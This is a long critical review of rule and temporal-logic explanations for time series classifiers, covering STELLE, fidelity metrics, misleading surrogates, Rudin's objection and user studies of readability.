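*Guided by Stars* introduces STELLE, a classifier that produces STL formulas for single predictions and for whole classes. STELLE learns from true labels, so its explanations concern its own predictions, not those of a separate black box.

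STELLE starts with a collection of small formulas called concepts. A program generates templates with at most five nodes (operators and conditions) and fills in many time windows and thresholds. It computes each formula's margins on a set of reference series and keeps the formula only if its list of margins differs enough from the lists of those already kept. The limit is a cosine similarity of 0.99, or a difference in direction of about 8 degrees, so many similar formulas can remain. The final collection has 500 concepts per channel and at least 1,000 in total. No person selects the concepts, and the paper calls them human-interpretable only in the sense that they are short.

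The obvious way to describe a series with these concepts would be to compute its margin for each one. STELLE first computes a different score, which uses random reference series (5,000 of them, according to Ferfoglia):

score = average over the reference series of [similarity to the given series × margin of the concept on the reference series].

The score should be high if series that resemble the given one satisfy the concept. Ferfoglia and colleagues defined similarity as 2 exp(−d²/ε) − 1, where d is the distance between the two series and ε sets how quickly similarity falls as d grows. This is 1 for identical series and approaches −1 for very different ones. *Guided by Stars* instead gives d²/ε, which increases as the series become less alike.

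Take two reference series and let ε be 1:

| Reference series | d² | Margin of the concept | Similarity, earlier version | Similarity, later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the given series | 0.5 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| Far from the given series | 4 | −1 | −0.96 | 4 |

The earlier version gives a score of (0.21 + 0.96)/2 = 0.59, and the later one gives (0.5 − 4)/2 = −1.75, which is negative even though the close series satisfies the concept. A neural network can learn to reverse the sign, so this need not reduce accuracy. But the later score does not match the paper's description of the score as the degree to which the series satisfies the concept.

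STELLE then compares the series' actual margin with the margins of other classes. In an example from Ferfoglia's thesis, a series has a margin of 0.8 for a concept. The margins in class 0 have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and those in class 1 have a mean of −0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The series is (0.8 + 0.6)/0.2 = 7 standard deviations from the mean of class 1 but only 1 from the mean of class 0, so the concept is strong evidence for class 0.

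STELLE multiplies the two numbers for every concept and class, compresses the products to between −1 and 1, and feeds them into a neural network that returns the label. ERing, a dataset of finger movements, has four channels and six classes, which gives up to 2,000 concepts and 12,000 network inputs. With that many inputs and one hidden layer of 256 units, the smallest width in the search, the network would have about 3 million weights, more than ten times as many as the FCN. Only the inputs to this network are interpretable, so although *Guided by Stars* calls STELLE interpretable by design, understanding how the network combines them still requires an explanation method.

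Ferfoglia tested the contribution of each part of the system on synthetic data. The full system had an accuracy of 93.3%, compared with 90% for a version that used only the raw margins and 61.7% for one without the comparison between classes. The raw margins also led to longer explanations, averaging 28.4 nodes instead of 16.3. The similarity score therefore seems to help, although the raw-margin version is simpler, more transparent and almost as accurate.

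### How STELLE explains one prediction

STELLE uses integrated gradients to find which concepts mattered for a prediction. This method gradually raises all the network's inputs from zero to their actual values and adds up how much each one contributes to the change in the output. STELLE ranks the concepts by how much their contribution to the chosen class differs from their average contribution to the other classes. It keeps the top concepts that together account for 80% of the total.

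The program then adjusts the formulas to separate the series from other classes. Suppose one concept is "eventually[30, 40] x ≥ 2". The series has a margin of 1.2, and three training series from other classes have margins of −0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, so two of them also satisfy the formula. The program raises the threshold by 0.8, halfway between 0.4 and 1.2. The formula becomes "eventually[30, 40] x ≥ 2.8", which none of the three other series satisfies.

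The program also negates any formula that is false for the series, then simplifies the formulas and joins them with "and". For one ERing series, the explanation is that channel 1 reaches at least 2.156 between steps 30 and 40.

The adjustment makes the explanation a better classifier but a less faithful description of the network. In the example, the network used a concept with a threshold of 2. The adjusted threshold of 2.8 comes from the training series of other classes, and the network never used it.

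### How STELLE chooses a class description

To describe a class, STELLE collects the explanations of all its training series and joins a few of them with "or". It solves a minimum-cost set cover problem to choose formulas that together cover every series with the fewest nodes in total.

Suppose six training heartbeats belong to the class "infarction", and their explanations include these five formulas:

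| Formula | Nodes | Heartbeats covered |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 3 | 4, 5 |
| C | 4 | 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| D | 9 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| E | 2 | 6 |

Formula D covers every heartbeat by itself but has a weight of 9. A, B and E together have a total weight of 8. A and C have a total weight of 7, which is the minimum, so the class description is "A or C". If the description could leave out one heartbeat, A and B would be enough, with a total weight of 6.

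The program counts a heartbeat as covered by a formula if its margin lies outside the range of margins found in all the other classes, whether or not the heartbeat satisfies the formula. For example, if the other classes have margins from −1 to −0.2, a heartbeat with a margin of −1.5 is covered even though the formula is false for it. A description can therefore cover every training series of its class and still be false for some of them.

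Another problem is that choosing no formulas at all would satisfy the published constraint. The constraint requires the number of chosen formulas that cover each series to be at least as large as a certain setting, which is 0 in the experiments. Ferfoglia describes a similar setting as the share of series that a description may leave out. If that is the intended meaning, a setting of 0 requires the description to cover every training series.

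### Accuracy

*Guided by Stars* compares STELLE with 20 other classifiers on ten datasets from the UEA archive. STELLE's mean accuracy was 0.64. The others averaged 0.73 and ranged from 0.63 to 0.80, and only one, a nearest-neighbour method, scored lower than STELLE. The paper describes the results as competitive. That is reasonable for some datasets, such as BasicMotions, where STELLE reached 0.96 and the others averaged 0.98, but on Handwriting STELLE reached only 0.20 and the others averaged 0.47.

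Ferfoglia later reports a mean of 0.73 on the same datasets, which would rank STELLE 13th of the 21 methods. But the ten accuracies in that table average 0.68, which would rank it 19th.

### How well the class descriptions work

*Guided by Stars* evaluates the explanations on three datasets, chosen because the analysis finished fastest on them. All three are among those where STELLE's accuracy was high. BasicMotions and Epilepsy record people's movements in four classes each, and ERing has six classes. In the table, coverage (which the paper calls recall) is the share of a class's series that satisfy its description, and specificity is the share of other classes' series that do not. The sizes are averages after simplification.

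| | BasicMotions | ERing | Epilepsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of STELLE | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Nodes, explanation of a correct prediction | 9.1 | 3.8 | 9.2 |
| Nodes, class description | 30.2 | 8.7 | 101.8 |
| Coverage | 50.0% | 66.7% | 74.6% |
| Specificity | 97.5% | 98.7% | 93.9% |
| Reported separability | 60.6% | 71.4% | 71.8% |
| Separability implied by coverage and specificity | 86% | 93% | 89% |

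The descriptions rarely fit series from other classes, but they miss many series from their own. On BasicMotions, half the series do not satisfy the description of their class, although STELLE classifies 96% of series correctly. A class description does not explain the label of a series that fails to satisfy it.

Coverage may be low because of how the descriptions are built, judging by their sizes. If each class description consists of explanations of average length joined by "or", it contains about three explanations for BasicMotions, two for ERing and ten for Epilepsy. The archive's training sets have about 10, 5 and 34 series per class, respectively. Each explanation would then account for only about three training series, so the descriptions may partly memorise the training set. The descriptions are also hard to read. A condition such as "eventually[30, 40] x ≥ 2" has two nodes, so a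 description with 102 nodes is about as long as 34 such conditions joined by "and" or "or".

Separability is the share of correct results when every series is checked against every class's description. BasicMotions has four equal classes, so a quarter of these checks involve the series' own class, and separability should be (50.0 + 3 × 97.5)/4, or about 86%, not the reported 60.6%. Even descriptions that no series satisfied would score 75%. The reported precision of 87.0% (the share of series satisfying a description that belong to its class) agrees with the coverage and specificity, so the separability figure is probably the wrong one. Ferfoglia's thesis repeats all of these figures.

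The explanations of single predictions have a separability of 100%, which is the share of training series from other classes for which the formula gives the opposite answer. The program adjusts the formulas to these series, and its settings in the experiments favoured separation over short formulas. A formula could also get a perfect score by fitting only one series, for example by requiring the reading at point 12 to be between 0.731 and 0.732. The class descriptions were scored differently, on test series, so the drop from 100% to 60–72% does not show how much STELLE loses by combining explanations.

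STELLE uses the true labels to select the explanations for each class, but a table caption in the thesis presents coverage, specificity and precision as measures of faithfulness to the black-box model. This mismatch matters little on BasicMotions, where the true label and the prediction agree for 96% of series. On Handwriting they disagree for 80%, so a description built from the true labels could be accurate about the data but give very little information about what the model does.

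The published description of ERing's class 2 also shows that the simplification is incomplete. *Guided by Stars* lists three "pathways" into the class. One requires channel 1 to reach 1.84 between steps 12 and 19. Another adds the requirement that channel 2 stay at or below −0.33 from step 29 to step 38. The second is redundant because any series that meets it also meets the first. The thesis prints a version with two pathways.

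### Ships and heartbeats

The thesis also applies STELLE to the ship tracks, where the class descriptions work well. The description of normal ships had 13 nodes and separated 98.5% of the tracks. When Ferfoglia let explanations leave out up to 10% of the series, the description shrank to 8 nodes and separated 99.75%. In the shorter description, the x coordinate starts at 64.33 or more, stays at 40.13 or more until some moment between steps 13 and 35 when it is at most 58.68, and at some point falls to 29.67 or less. This means the ship starts far out, does not come in too quickly and ends up near the harbour. The tree by Liang and colleagues needed only two conditions for the same ships, so these classes are easy to describe.

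On ECG200, the explanations of correctly classified heartbeats separated on average 99.9% of the other class for class 0 and 98.0% for class 1. The class descriptions did much worse, separating 85.3% of heartbeats for class 0 and 53.1% for class 1. A formula that every heartbeat satisfies would do better than 53.1%, because at least 62 of the 100 test heartbeats belong to class 1. Ferfoglia labels class 1 "infarction" and attributes the failure to the variety of infarctions. The explanations for this class had 40 different structures among 62 heartbeats, so a single short formula could not represent them.

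The class names are almost certainly swapped. STELLE classified 62 test heartbeats correctly as class 1, but the whole dataset contains only 67 infarctions. If class 1 were "infarction", at most five would be left for the training set of 100. Class 1 is therefore probably "normal", which has 133 recordings. In that case, the normal heartbeats lack a common formula, and the medical interpretation in the thesis is backwards. For example, one explanation for class 1 requires the signal to stay at or below −0.66 from point 20 to point 44. Ferfoglia interprets this as the flattened shape of an infarcted heartbeat, but it would describe a normal one.

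## How faithful and how readable are the extracted rules?

A class description is useful only if it is true of the model and simple enough to use. Researchers usually measure faithfulness by counting how often the surrogate's labels match the model's, and readability by counting rules, conditions or nodes. These counts are easy to compute, but a surrogate can match every label while relying on different patterns from the model, and people can misunderstand even a short rule.

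### Two models with identical labels

Suppose that engines with a certain fault run hot soon after starting and cool suddenly near the end of the recording. Every faulty recording in the archive has both an early peak and a late fall, and no healthy one has either. Two simple models could detect the fault:

- The peak model returns "fault" if any reading from minute 0 to minute 4 is at least 3 degrees.
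- The fall model returns "fault" if the temperature drops by at least 2 degrees from one minute to the next, at any time from minute 7 to minute 11.

| Recording | Readings, minutes 0 to 11 | Peak model | Fall model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0, 1, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0 | Fault | Fault |
| Test 2 | 0, 0, 2, 4, 2, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, −1, 0 | Fault | Fault |
| Test 3 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | Normal | Normal |
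| Test 4 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Normal | Normal |
| Edited A | 0, 1, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Fault | Normal |
| Edited B | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0 | Normal | Fault |

If the fall model is the black box and the peak model is its surrogate, fidelity on the test recordings is 100%. It would still be 100% on a thousand more recordings from the same engines, because the early peak and the late fall always occur together. Yet the surrogate's rule is wrong, because it tests for the peak while the black box responds to the fall. Detecting this error requires recordings that contain only one of the two patterns. Recording A is test 1 with the temperature held at 1 degree from minute 7, which removes the late fall. Recording B is test 1 without its early peak. The models disagree on both.

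Recordings like A could easily occur, for example if a new cooling system prevented the sudden fall. An engineer who had read the surrogate's rule would then expect the black box to keep reporting faults, but it would stop.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) use the same idea in *How do I fool you?* to prove that a surrogate with perfect fidelity can mislead. Their black box returns 1 when a feature x₂ is at least 0, and their surrogate returns 1 when another feature, x₁, is at least 0. In their data x₁ always equals x₂, so the two models always give the same output. Someone who objects to the use of x₂ could not tell from the surrogate that the black box uses it.

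High fidelity shows that a surrogate can predict the black box's labels on recordings like those in the test set, but only if the test set is fairly large. A surrogate that disagrees with the black box on 18% of all recordings still has about a 5% chance of matching it on all 15 recordings in a random sample. The experiments with event counts held out that number for ECG200 and GunPoint.

### Where to measure fidelity

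A single fidelity score can also hide where the disagreements are. Here is an invented example with 100 heartbeats:

| Heartbeats | Number | Same label from the surrogate | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 86 | 86% |
| Black box returns "normal" | 80 | 78 | 98% |
| Black box returns "infarction" | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Black box is correct | 88 | 83 | 94% |
| Black box is wrong | 12 | 3 | 25% |

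The overall score is weak evidence that the surrogate is faithful, because one that always returned "normal" would score 80%. The surrogate misses 12 of the 20 cases that the black box labels "infarction", so its rules are of little use for understanding when the black box gives that label. It also fails to reproduce most of the black box's mistakes. Its accuracy is 92%, compared with 88% for the black box, so its rules make the black box seem more accurate than it is.

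Published fidelity scores can be misleading. In *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2021), Ramon, Martens and colleagues extracted small decision trees from models of online behaviour and text. One model predicts whether a Flickr photo is popular, and the first tree extracted from it had a fidelity of 63.2%. About 36.9% of the photos are popular, and Ramon and colleagues set the model's threshold so that it would return "popular" about that often. A tree that always returned "not popular" would therefore have a fidelity of about 63.1%.

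A second score in the same paper reveals the problem. It combines precision (how often the model agrees when the tree returns "popular") and recall (how many of the model's "popular" labels the tree reproduces) as

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The Flickr tree scored 0.84%, so it hardly ever reproduced a "popular" label. But this score depends on which class we count as positive. In a dataset of film viewers, Movielens100, about 71% belong to the positive class. Always returning that class would score about 83%, while the extracted tree scored 82%. It is safer to report fidelity for each class and compare the overall score with a constant answer. One way to make the comparison is

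(fidelity − fidelity of the constant answer) / (1 − fidelity of the constant answer).

The rescaled score is 0 for a surrogate that does no better than a constant answer and 1 for a perfect match. The event-count tree's 0.89 on ECG200 becomes (0.89 − 0.67)/(1 − 0.67), or about 0.67.

With two classes, we can work out fidelity on the model's mistakes even if a paper does not report it. The share of all inputs on which the model is wrong and the surrogate gives the same wrong label is

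(fidelity − surrogate's accuracy + model's error rate) / 2.

In the heartbeat example, this is (0.86 − 0.92 + 0.12)/2 = 0.03, or 3 heartbeats in 100. A later and much better tree for Flickr had a fidelity of 83.7% and an accuracy of 79.7%, and the model's error rate was 17.7%. By the same formula, the tree repeated the model's mistake on 10.8% of all photos, which is about 61% of the model's mistakes. It matched the model on about 89% of the photos that the model labelled correctly. For the Facebook model in the same paper, the figures are similar, at 57% and 86%. Rules with a fidelity of 80% or more can therefore miss around 40% of the model's mistakes, which are often what a developer most wants to find.

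Finally, researchers need to test fidelity on unfamiliar inputs separately. They could remove one pattern at a time, as in recordings A and B, or use recordings from a different sensor. Edited recordings can be unrealistic, so researchers should keep those results separate from results on ordinary recordings. If fidelity drops sharply on plausible edits, the surrogate may still predict the model's labels well on ordinary recordings, but its conditions are probably not the ones the model uses.

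The main results for time series cover only parts of this, and none of their headline scores separates the model's mistakes from its correct labels. Mekonnen, Longo and Dondio give one fidelity score per dataset and network for their event-count trees, and a stability score. L2GTX's score does not test the merged description, and STELLE's coverage and specificity use the true labels instead of the model's. Craven went further and examined where TREPAN's trees disagreed with the networks. The formula above also applies to his exchange-rate tree, which matched the network on about 83% of the days when the network was right and 75% when it was wrong.

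### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". An explanation that reproduced everything the black box computes could replace it, so a separate explanation must be inaccurate for some inputs. If it matches the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who cannot tell which cases those are has no reason to trust it. Rudin concludes that we should use models that people can understand in the first place for high-stakes decisions.

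Rudin also points out that an explanation can reproduce a model's labels but give the wrong reasons for them. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, and COMPAS might use only those two. The simple model would then describe a pattern in the scores, not how COMPAS computes them. Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

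The argument about the 10% of cases where the labels differ is weaker than the one about reasons, because a user who has both models can run them on the same heartbeat and see the difference immediately. This check doesn't reveal when the labels match for different reasons, as in test 1 above. Raising fidelity from 90% to 100% would make all the labels match but might leave all the differences in reasons.

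Rudin calls the general trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, although defenders of black boxes argue that readable models may be less accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1%, and interpretable results helped her team correct the data. She also reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS.

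However, her claim mainly concerns data with meaningful features, and the individual readings of a time series are not meaningful in that way. STELLE was less accurate than nearly all its competitors, and the one-shapelet tree for GunPoint makes more mistakes than the FCN. INSHAPE does better, but a deep network makes its final decision. At present, readable models for time series are often less accurate, though these results don't show that they have to be.

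Ramon and colleagues agree with Rudin that developers should first check whether a simple model is good enough. Their example is a dating site, where small trees appeared to be more accurate than the black box. But the published numbers for one of these trees cannot all be right. The tree reportedly matched the black box on 93.1% of users and was 99.6% accurate, while the black box was 82.7% accurate. Two models that disagree on only 6.9% of users cannot differ by 17 points in accuracy.

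Another reply is that the black box may already be in use. A hospital that bought a heart monitor cannot replace the monitor's classifier with a decision tree, but it still needs to know how the classifier behaves. In that case, Rudin's advice applies mainly to the hospital's next purchase.

A third reply is that auditors can work with an imperfect surrogate if they know how often it disagrees with the black box. Suppose a surrogate returns "infarction" for 30% of recordings from one clinic and 12% from another, and disagrees with the black box on at most 5% of recordings from each. The black box must then return "infarction" for at least 25% at the first clinic and at most 17% at the second, so its rates also differ between the clinics. The auditor needs the disagreement rate for each clinic, because an average of 5% could include a much higher rate at one of them. An auditor with access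 to the black box could count its labels directly, so the surrogate is more useful for choosing which comparisons to make.

Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025) reply more broadly in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* that an explanation can help a doctor predict what a system will do even if it does not reproduce the system's reasoning, much as scientists learn from simplified models. They cite a study in which radiologists working with an AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the AI highlighted the relevant parts of the X-ray. They also acknowledge experiments in which explanations made people more likely to rely too much on an AI. Zerilli similarly argues in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that an explanation need not follow a system's internal logic if it gives the right kind of reason and helps people track the system's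 behaviour.

These defences hold only if the explanation still works when the input changes. Hatherley and colleagues value being able to predict how changing the input would affect the output. The peak model would fail at this, despite its perfect fidelity on the test recordings. So even if an explanation doesn't have to copy the model's calculations, we still need to test it on altered inputs.

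### Surrogates that hide what a model uses

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether a high-fidelity surrogate could persuade people to trust a model they would otherwise reject. They used records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States, with 37 features for each defendant. They first asked 47 law students which features a model should and should not use. The students considered race and gender the least acceptable, and previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court the most acceptable.

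They then built a set of rules that used race and gender but neither of the acceptable features. This set served as the "black box", although its rules were readable so that some participants could judge it directly. To explain it, they adapted a method that searches for short rules with high fidelity, so that they could exclude some features and favor others. This produced three explanations with almost the same fidelity.

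In the main experiment, each of 41 students saw either the black box or one of the explanations, and decided whether they trusted the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The black box's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with neither set of features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with both sets | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with only the acceptable features | 98.2% | 88% |

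Each group had only about ten people, and 9.1% is one person out of eleven. Even so, a difference between 9.1% and 88% is very unlikely to be chance. The students had also read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

The paper includes a condition under which such an explanation must exist. Suppose users accept an explanation that disagrees with the black box on at most 5% of inputs, and the best readable explanation disagrees on 1%. Suppose also that the best model of any kind without the forbidden features disagrees with the black box on 1%, and that a readable explanation of this second model loses another 1% of fidelity if it avoids those features too. Lakkaraju and Bastani's theorem counts the second number twice:

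1% + 2 × 1% + 1% = 4%.

This is below 5%, so an acceptable explanation can omit the forbidden features entirely. Staying below 5% is easiest when other features carry almost the same information as the forbidden ones, as a postcode may do for race.

With time series, this can happen without any intention to mislead, because a surrogate's rules can describe only what their vocabulary can express. Suppose a heartbeat classifier relies on a faint electrical hum that occurs only in recordings from one hospital, which treats most of the infarctions. A surrogate whose conditions describe only large peaks and dips cannot represent the hum. If large dips are also more common in those recordings, the surrogate may still reach high fidelity with a rule that looks medically sensible, and a cardiologist would probably find that rule more convincing than an accurate one about the hum.

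Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest letting users ask for several explanations of the same model, for instance one that shows how it treats people of different races. In a small follow-up, six students could do this, and only one of them trusted the black box. For the heartbeat classifier, one could similarly extract rules again with the hospital or the noise level as an extra feature. This helps only if someone already suspects the right feature. Removing the noise from the recordings and running the classifier again would be a more direct test.

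### What higher fidelity costs

The easiest way to raise fidelity is to use a larger surrogate. A decision tree with at most d tests on each path can have up to 2ᵈ rules, one per leaf, with up to d conditions each. That is at most 8 rules and 24 conditions for d = 3, 32 rules and 160 conditions for d = 5, and 256 rules and 2,048 conditions for d = 8. Real trees are usually smaller, but the event-count trees for FordA still have about 21 rules, and STELLE's descriptions for Epilepsy average 102 nodes.

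Ramon and colleagues measured the fidelity of their trees at each depth from 1 to 5, the maximum they allowed. Fidelity generally rose with depth, as expected, but on some datasets it hardly changed. On those datasets, a reader can use the smallest tree with little loss of fidelity.

Ramon and colleagues also tried to improve small trees by combining related features into "metafeatures", such as all Facebook pages about machine learning. The original models use thousands of features, such as whether someone liked a particular page. Very few people like any single page, so a rule about one explains few predictions. For time series, event clusters serve the same purpose as metafeatures.

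The table compares trees that use the original features with trees that use automatically generated metafeatures. The constant answer is calculated from the class shares. Overlap measures how similar the trees are when researchers extract them again from resampled data. For two trees, it is the number of features they share divided by the number of distinct features they use in total. If one tree uses an early peak, a late fall and a dip, and another uses an early peak, a long rise and a late peak, the overlap is 1/5, or 20%.

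| Dataset | Constant answer | Fidelity, original features | Fidelity, metafeatures | Overlap, original features | Overlap, metafeatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movielens100 | 71.1% | 72.4% | 75.3% | 5.9% | 5.5% |
| Movielens1m | 71.7% | 75.5% | 78.9% | 8.5% | 75.2% |
| Facebook | 67.6% | 75.1% | 81.7% | 11.7% | 18.8% |
| 20news | 95.8% | 96.4% | 96.1% | 26.5% | 15.8% |
| Flickr | 63.1% | 63.2% | 83.7% | 38.4% | 38.7% |

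Over all nine datasets, metafeatures raised fidelity by about 6 points on average without making the trees deeper than 5. Better features can therefore sometimes raise fidelity when extra rules cannot. But the categories that are easiest to understand may not give the highest fidelity. On Movielens1m, a tree based on 18 expert-made categories had a fidelity of 71.5%, slightly lower than always giving the same answer.

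The overlap scores are a reason not to read too much into one tree. On Movielens100, two trees extracted from slightly different samples have almost no features in common, although they explain models of the same behaviour. Ramon and colleagues call this overlap stability, and found that it tended to be lower with larger trees and more metafeatures. It differs from stability under small changes to a series. For a time series classifier, one could repeat the rule extraction on resampled series and check which conditions recur.

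Rule sets can also leave some inputs unexplained. In *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*, Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022) train 100 decision trees on a black box's labels. From all the trees, they collect the rules that are short enough, cover enough cases and match the black box on a minimum share of those cases. The program then repeatedly picks the rule that covers the most cases not yet covered, until few remain.

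Yuan and colleagues varied the minimum fidelity from 70% to 90% on ten tabular datasets. As the minimum rose, rules needed more conditions and each covered fewer cases. On problems with two classes, the program needed more rules to make up for this, but with more than two classes it sometimes returned fewer, because not enough rules qualified. The share of cases covered by at least one rule dropped considerably on every dataset as the minimum approached 90%.

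They also compared their method with a single surrogate tree, setting the minimum fidelity at 85% for both. Their rule sets covered nearly all cases on most two-class problems with at most two conditions per rule. The single tree needed fewer rules, but its rules had to be longer for similar coverage because they all start with the same test. So a tree and a rule set with the same fidelity can be hard to read in different ways.

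Parrón Verdasco and García-Cuesta (2024) found a similar pattern in *An Interpretable Rule Creation Method for Black-Box Models based on Surrogate Trees*. Requiring higher precision from each rule gives fewer rules and lower coverage, and covering the remaining cases takes more rules. On average, their method used about 11 rules and covered 89% of cases. Parrón Verdasco and García-Cuesta deliberately give no default answer for the rest because they would rather leave a case unexplained than explain it badly.

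Measuring fidelity only on the cases that the rules cover is reasonable, but it makes scores hard to compare. If rules cover 60% of all cases and match the black box on 95% of those, they reproduce its label for only 57% of inputs. A tree that covers every case with 85% fidelity reproduces the label for 85%. Papers on rule sets therefore need to report coverage together with fidelity.

### Can people use the rules?

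Node counts measure readability only roughly, so some researchers have tested rules on people. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, cited by Lakkaraju and Bastani, found that people work out a model's output less accurately when the explanation is longer. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), people used rules about an alien's tastes to recommend food or to determine whether a change would affect the alien's satisfaction. In the pilot studies, the number of lines and the length of the output clause affected how long people took to answer, but whether "and" or "or" joined the conditions made no significant difference. Asking people to answer quickly made them much less accurate, which matters if doctors are to consult rules in an emergency.

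Layout also matters, but the best layout seems to depend on the task. Yuan and colleagues summarise one study in which people did best with tables and another in which trees supported investment decisions better than a hierarchical table. In a third study they summarise, structured text was better than both tables and trees for finding the conditions that lead to an action. In another study, lining up the same feature across rules made people faster but hardly changed their accuracy.

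Yuan and colleagues then tested their own display, a tree with one column per feature, on 24 students with experience of machine learning. The first eight scored questions asked the students to identify which rule a symbol stood for or to find a rule with a given condition. At least 22 of the 24 answered each question correctly, so the students could clearly read the display. These tasks did not test the harder question of whether they could predict what the black box would do with a new loan application.

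Temporal logic formulas seem to be harder to use than their precision suggests. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023) reports experiments in which people judged whether systems described by such formulas would behave as required. It concludes that the formulas are not inherently interpretable to humans, and that experts overestimate how easy they are. The task was to check a system's specification, so the result does not carry over directly to class descriptions, but it gives good reason to doubt that an STL description is readable just because it is short.

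Testing only easy cases can also limit what a user study shows. *Time is Not Enough* (2024) includes a user study of explanations for whole classes in UCR datasets. It left out FordB and another dataset because the important features of their classes were very hard to distinguish. This makes sense for comparing explanation methods, but it limits the results to problems where the classes already look different and excludes data like FordB's engine noise, with which people most need help.

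*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) is the most informative recent experiment on time series. Two hundred people saw synthetic series with explanations that marked which parts mattered, then predicted a simulated AI's decisions. The experimenters designed the series so that neither expert knowledge nor visual intuition would help. They knew exactly what the AI responded to, so they could make the explanations 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct.

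When explanations were less correct, fewer people predicted the model's output well, but performance did not drop slightly for everyone. Some differences in correctness had no clear effect on understanding. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants did much better than chance. These explanations were highlights rather than rules, and a clear rule might have helped more people. Still, many people can be unable to predict a model's output even when the explanation is faithful.

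A bad explanation can also be worse than none. In *XForecast* (2024), people drew forecasts for 20 time series, first without and then with a written explanation of a model's forecast. Explanations that had passed an automatic test of usefulness improved people's accuracy by 5%, while the others reduced it by 11%. Forecasting differs from classification, but the experiment measured what people could do with an explanation, not just whether they liked it.

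In the Leiden master's thesis *Generating Natural Language Explanations for Deep Time Series Classification Models*, Pourghasem (2025) measured preference between two kinds of text about single predictions. A fixed template produced one and a large language model wrote the other, both based on attribution scores, which estimate how much each reading contributed to the label. The thesis calls the template "rule-based", but the template contains no if-then rules about a class.

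Twelve people took part, three of whom were familiar with explainable AI. Each rated both texts for 12 recordings of human movement, two for each of six activities such as walking and sitting. They preferred the language model's text in 77.8% of responses. The nine non-experts also rated it significantly more faithful, although Pourghasem notes that the template is fully faithful to the scores by design. She suggests they may have judged the template less faithful because it was less clear. The significance tests treat repeated answers from the same person as independent, so they probably overstate the certainty of these differences.

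Participants' preference for a text does not show that they understood the model, because none of them had to predict the classifier's label for a new recording. In earlier trials, the language model sometimes treated attribution scores as sensor readings and described movements that the scores could not show. Pourghasem corrected this with an extra instruction, but a participant who saw only a faulty text might well have found it clear and helpful.

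A better test of extracted rules would have people predict the black box's labels with and without the rules, and would include series in which patterns that normally occur together appear separately. An answer should count as correct only if it matches the black box's label. For example, someone who follows the peak model's rule would predict "fault" for recording A. A test of whether they understood the rule would mark this correct, but the black box returns "normal".

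## Why can a correct class description leave a single prediction unexplained?

The peak model's rule misleads people because the black box responds to a different pattern. But a class rule can also be entirely correct and still not explain why one recording got its label. Suppose a black box looks for three patterns in engine recordings of 100 readings each:

- A: an early rise in temperature
- B: a high peak
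- C: a sudden drop late in the recording

Suppose a black box returns "fault" if a recording has both an early rise (A) and a high peak (B), or if it meets a third condition (C). Otherwise it returns "normal". A researcher extracts the rule "A and B, therefore fault". This rule is correct because the black box returns "fault" for every recording that has both A and B.

The table covers 100 invented recordings that the black box labels "fault". Its last three columns give the new label after one pattern is removed from the recording.

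| Patterns present | Recordings | Does the rule apply? | Label without A | Label without B | Label without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60 | Yes | Normal | Normal | – |
| A, B and C | 15 | Yes | Fault | Fault | Fault |
| C only | 25 | No | – | – | Normal |

The rule explains the predictions well for the 60 recordings that have only A and B, since removing either pattern changes the label, but the other 40 need a different explanation.

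### When another pattern is enough

The 25 recordings with only a late drop do not satisfy the rule, so an engineer cannot use it to explain them. Real class descriptions also fail to cover some series. On BasicMotions, half the series do not satisfy STELLE's description of their own class. *Explaining time series classifiers through meaningful perturbation and optimisation* (Meng, Wagner and Triguero, 2023) points out that real data are varied, so a model may rely on different features for different groups of series, and gives this as a reason for explaining predictions individually.

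The 15 recordings with all three patterns are easier to overlook because they satisfy the rule. The rule's coverage is 75%, but these recordings make up a fifth of those it covers. Removing the early rise from one of them does not change the prediction, because the late drop is enough by itself. Removing the late drop does not change it either, because the rise and the peak are enough together.

The patterns can matter even when removing any one of them leaves the output unchanged. Meng and colleagues describe a classifier with three yes-or-no inputs that returns 1 only if all three are 1. If the inputs are 0, 0 and 1, changing either 0 to 1 has no effect, but changing both makes the output 1. A method that changes one input at a time would therefore assign no importance to either of them. To avoid this, Meng and colleagues search for the smallest group of features whose change would alter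 the output most. An engine recording with all three patterns has two such groups, because removing A and C gives "normal" and so does removing B and C.

Whether A and B caused the label in these 15 cases depends on how the black box works. One program might test for the late drop first and return "fault" immediately, without testing for a rise or a peak. Another might test for the rise and the peak first. Both would return the same label for every possible recording, so nobody could tell them apart from their labels alone.

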